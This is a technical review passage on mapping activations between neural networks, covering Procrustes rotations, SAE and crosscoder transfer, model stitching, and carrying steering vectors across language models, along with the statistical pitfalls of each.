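A lens translates activations between layers of one model. Researchers also fit maps between models, either to reuse one model's SAE, probe or steering vector in another, or to argue that the two models have learned the same features. The claim that they have learned the same features needs much stronger evidence, because a map can connect two models that have little in common.

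### Orthogonal Procrustes

Suppose two models of equal width process the same n tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are their centred activations for token i. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that brings the first set closest to the second:

R = argmin Σᵢ ‖Qaᵢ − bᵢ‖², over all orthogonal matrices Q.

Rotations preserve length, so the error is smallest when Σᵢ bᵢ·(Qaᵢ) is largest. Let M = Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ, with singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries sₖ ≥ 0. The sum to maximise then equals

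Σₖ sₖ (UᵀQV)ₖₖ.

No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the maximum comes when UᵀQV is the identity, which gives **R = UVᵀ**.

A rotation fits exactly only if every pair of tokens has the same dot product in both models. A good fit on new text therefore shows that the two models arrange that text in nearly the same shape, but not that their later layers use that shape in the same way.

A single rotation converts both reading and writing directions from one model to another, but with general linear maps, each kind of direction needs its own map. If F predicts the second model's activations b from the first model's activations a, and G predicts a from b, then a writing direction d in the first model becomes Fd in the second, and a reading direction r becomes Gᵀr.

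### Why a close fit on few examples proves little

A general linear map has d free weights for each output coordinate, where d is the width of the first model. If n activations from that model are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most d, some linear map sends them exactly to any n targets, even the correct targets in shuffled order. For a model with 2,304 coordinates, a perfect fit on 2,000 tokens is therefore no evidence that the two models are related.

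Rotations are more constrained, but they can also fit unrelated data. For example, two independent sets of n = 100 random vectors of equal length in d = 2,304 dimensions have nearly the same shape, because the vectors in each set are nearly orthogonal to one another. The best rotation from one set to the other leaves a squared error of about n/(2d), or 2% of the total. The fit therefore has to be measured on held-out tokens and compared with that of a map fitted to shuffled pairs.

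### One SAE for nine Pythia models

McCann trained an SAE on one of nine Pythia-70m runs and applied it to the others. The average explained variance (1 minus the FVU) ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers. It was negative in most of the network, meaning the SAE did worse than always predicting the mean. After a Procrustes rotation, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. In a two-layer toy transformer trained on bracket sequences, the rotation brought explained variance to within 0.025 of its value on the run the SAE was trained on. McCann's abstract gives the 0.025 figure without limiting it to the toy model, but the detailed Pythia results support only the 0.85 to 0.99 range.

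This is good evidence that the runs keep similar information in different coordinates. The coordinates also differ by more than their order, because the rotation was only about 7% closer to the best-matching permutation than to the identity, about as expected for a random rotation.

The explained variance is weaker evidence that the runs share individual features. In the toy model, the same SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the activations' mean and covariance, compared with 97.6% to 99.0% for rotated activations from another run. The right covariance is therefore enough to produce most of the score. McCann also ran the SAE on activations from two Pythia models given the same text and correlated each feature's activation in one model with its activation in the other. Rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, but at most about half of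 the features at any layer had a correlation above 0.5.

### Decoder columns that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each run and compared their decoder columns. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the columns had a counterpart in the other run with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

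This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, because an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates. If one run's activations are a random rotation of the other's, the decoder directions needed to reconstruct them rotate too. Each decoder column's best match among the other run's 4,096 columns, in 512 dimensions, would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.16.

McCann's method of matching columns doesn't remove the conflict. The paper describes pairing columns by their cosine and mentions no rotation beforehand. The SAEs may plausibly all have started from the same random columns and moved little in training, in which case the high cosines reflect the shared starting point. The paper doesn't state how the SAEs were initialised, but McCann used only about 65,000 tokens of Pythia activations, whereas Sarawatula and Klindt used 500 million. Training the SAEs from different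 random columns would test this explanation.

McCann concludes that cosine similarity between decoder columns is not enough to show that features are universal. If the columns match because of how they were initialised, the match is not evidence of universality.

### Stitching networks together

Model stitching joins the front of one network, the sender, to the back of another, the receiver, through a small layer. Only that layer is trained. When the combined network is as accurate as the receiver, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

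Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this conclusion with networks whose features they controlled. They added coloured backgrounds to images of handwritten digits, then trained some image classifiers to recognise the digit and others to recognise the colour. The stitch was a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image, with normalisation before and after it. On images where colour and digit always agreed, stitching a colour network into a digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network alone at all five layers tested.

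The colour network might have passed on information about the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain colour patches and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits, using only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The digit network scored 99.0% on its own task, and the stitched network scored 100% on the colours at every layer. They then replaced the sender with random noise in ten clusters, one per class, and the stitch worked again.

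The results on larger networks were mixed. ImageNet is a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Stylized ImageNet changes the photographs' textures so that a network must rely on shape.

| Sender → receiver | Accuracy (%), earliest to latest stitch | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4, 58.6, 61.5, 65.3, 70.4, 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6, 11.2, 17.6, 30.3, 45.5, 49.2 | 76.1 |
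| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.4, 19.0, 25.0, 46.2, 75.6, 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8, 4.1, 96.6, 100, 100, 100 | 76.1 |

The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. By this measure, photographs could be stitched into a birdsong classifier only at the last layer. Failures are also hard to interpret, because training may have failed to find a good map.

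Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering. Clustering is enough by the argument about small samples, because a sender that separates ten classes cleanly produces only ten clusters, however many images it processes. With more than ten dimensions, a linear map can usually send ten cluster centres anywhere, including to the places where the receiver represents its own ten classes. The map can also match clusters to the wrong classes. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to label every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9 and so on, and this worked, especially in later layers.

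Successful stitching therefore shows that the sender separates the classes in a form that a simple map can pass on, but not that the sender and receiver respond to the same properties of the input. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts this criticism and traces the problem to invariance, since ordinary stitching ignores which changes to the input leave each network's activations the same. A simple check is to test the stitched network on images where the colour doesn't match the digit.

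*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training a stitch on the task with training it to match the receiver's activations directly. Matching activations would rule out the relabelling trick, since the target for each 7 is the receiver's own activation for that 7. The noise result would still be possible, because a map from each noise cluster to the receiver's average activation for that class would give the right answer. A random sender is therefore a necessary control. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the stitch itself has learned.

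### Stitches between language models

Language models are harder to stitch by accident, because the map has to serve tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps in both directions between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained the maps to match activations and to undo each other. These are the losses on ordinary text:

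| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller → larger | Smaller → larger → smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.53 |

The GPT-2 stitch did about as well as the smaller model, which is the best one could expect if the sender limits the result. The Gemma stitch did much worse than either model alone. The impressive results in the last column are not evidence that the larger model uses the same features, just as splicing in an invertible map and its inverse would not be.

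Chen and colleagues carried whole SAEs from the smaller model to the larger one by applying the upward map to the decoder and the downward map to the encoder, as the writing and reading rules require. The carried SAEs worked better than random ones but worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because they can only read and write within a subspace as wide as the smaller model. Still, in Pythia, starting training from a carried SAE cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%.

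### Crosscoders and features that look new

Crosscoders use one set of features for both models, so they need no map between them. Each feature j has a single activation f_j but a separate decoder column for each model. Researchers often use crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version. If a feature's decoder column for the base model is close to zero, they count the feature as "chat-only", meaning that chat training introduced the concept.

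Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the usual sparsity penalty can produce such features when both models have the concept. The penalty is

λ Σⱼ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖),

where λ sets its strength. It causes two problems.

**Complete shrinkage.** Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.15 to the base model's, and λ is 0.4. If the true length is t and the crosscoder contributes a vector of length c, the loss is (t − c)² + 0.4c. The loss is smallest when c is t − 0.2, or zero if t is less than 0.2. The crosscoder therefore contributes a vector of length 0.8 for the chat model and nothing for the base model.

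In **latent decoupling**, a crosscoder represents a shared concept with a base-only and a chat-only feature that activate together, instead of with one feature that writes to both models. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favour the shared feature.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat column d and find the multiple of f·d that best fits the activations h of each model:

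β = Σ f (d·h) / (‖d‖² Σ f²),

summing over tokens. The ratio β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. Computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's errors and on its reconstructions shows which problem occurred. After shrinkage, the concept remains in the base model's error. After decoupling, it appears in the base model's reconstruction, because other features have rebuilt it.

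Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B failed this test. To fix the problem, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the largest feature activations across a batch of text and doesn't penalise column length. A decoupled pair then takes up two of the kept activations instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed. Delisle and Tan's crosscoders between layers depended on the penalty in a similar way, in addition to being distorted by PC1.

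Minder and colleagues also tested the features causally. They added selected features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features ranked most chat-specific by column length reduced the divergence near the start of the response by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the β ratios identified the more effective half, but column length didn't.

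Copying the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate the turns of a conversation is a simpler intervention, and it worked as well as or slightly better than using the best half of the features. Even a feature that passes every test may not be a new concept, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now activates on different text.

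### Testing the carried feature in the receiving model

A carried feature should be judged by whether it has its predicted effect in the receiving model, on inputs that were not used to fit the map or the feature. The effect of the receiving model's own version of the feature serves as a ceiling. The floor can be the effect of a control, such as a random direction that disturbs unrelated text as much as the carried feature does, or the same feature carried by a map fitted to shuffled pairs.

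Sadeghi and Becker come close to this design. They fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text, then used them to carry over probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. With the reading rule, probes carried into Llama and Qwen did nearly as well as those carried into Gemma, keeping at least 81% of the above-chance AUROC. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Using the reading rule for steering vectors lowered that share in all twelve cases, in one case to −13%. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the two concepts.

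The floor matters for their third concept, "unknown". Steering towards this concept makes a model answer "I don't know" more often. On questions the model answered wrongly and inconsistently, carried vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase that the receiving model's own vector did. But a random direction produced 16% of that increase in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 6% in Gemma, so the weakest transfers may be little better than random.

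Measuring cosine similarity can't replace testing a vector by steering with it. Two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet they steered 72% and 70% as strongly as it did.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested a more detailed prediction, that a carried vector changes the probabilities of other words much as the receiving model's own vector does. Murphy and Brostow rotated Jacobian-lens vectors between language models from different families, fitting each rotation on 6,000 words and testing it on 300 others. For each test word, they pushed the receiving model along the carried vector and recorded the change in the probabilities of 2,499 other words. The rank correlation with the changes caused by the model's own vector was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers.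 The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and shuffled rotations scored no higher than zero. A carried vector therefore reproduces much of the own vector's effect on other words. But a linear map fitted only on the models' unembedding rows reached 0.68, so at late layers the rotation added little to what the output vocabulary provides.

The same method carried vectors from text-only models into Qwen3-VL, a model that also takes images. Adding "elephant" minus "dog" to one half of a picture of two dogs should change the model's answer about that half only. Across 24 pairs of objects, the model's answer for the altered half was the new object 92% of the time, and never when the rotations were shuffled. On whole images, the success rate was 87%. Rotated GloVe vectors, which come from counts of which words occur together, reached 51%, so some of the transfer needs only word statistics.

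Transfer was weakest into image classifiers trained without any text. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotations for these classifiers on fewer than 600 class names, far below the number of dimensions in the language models, so only the results on the 120 held-out classes count as evidence. Carried vectors raised the intended class's score 23% as much as the classifier's own vectors did, and the scores of closely related classes rose by two thirds as much as the intended class's.

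A positive average may still be due to chance. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports Agarwal's results for steering vectors translated between five models. The translated vectors succeeded in 71.0% of comparisons, against 68.0% for the models' own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline, but their advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Gradients can't replace running the intervention. McCann used them to predict how the loss would change when each component of a model was replaced by its mean. Across five toy models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and in a Pythia-70m model it was 0.05. These comparisons used only ten and six components, but they show that the near-perfect estimates for SAE errors in Gemma-2-2B don't extend to every intervention. Integrated gradients reached correlations of at least 0.98, as expected,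 because averaging the gradient along the whole path mathematically gives the measured effect.

McCann then aligned the weights of two toy models as closely as possible and used the effects measured in one to predict those in the other. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models' outputs were almost identical. McCann also reports in the abstract that a rotation transfers steering vectors between runs, but the experiments apply the vectors only without rotation, so the claim that rotating them first would help is still a prediction.

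Researchers should also report results separately for each concept. Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language of a response and transferred them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transfer worked almost fully for some languages and failed almost completely for others, so few languages had results close to the average.
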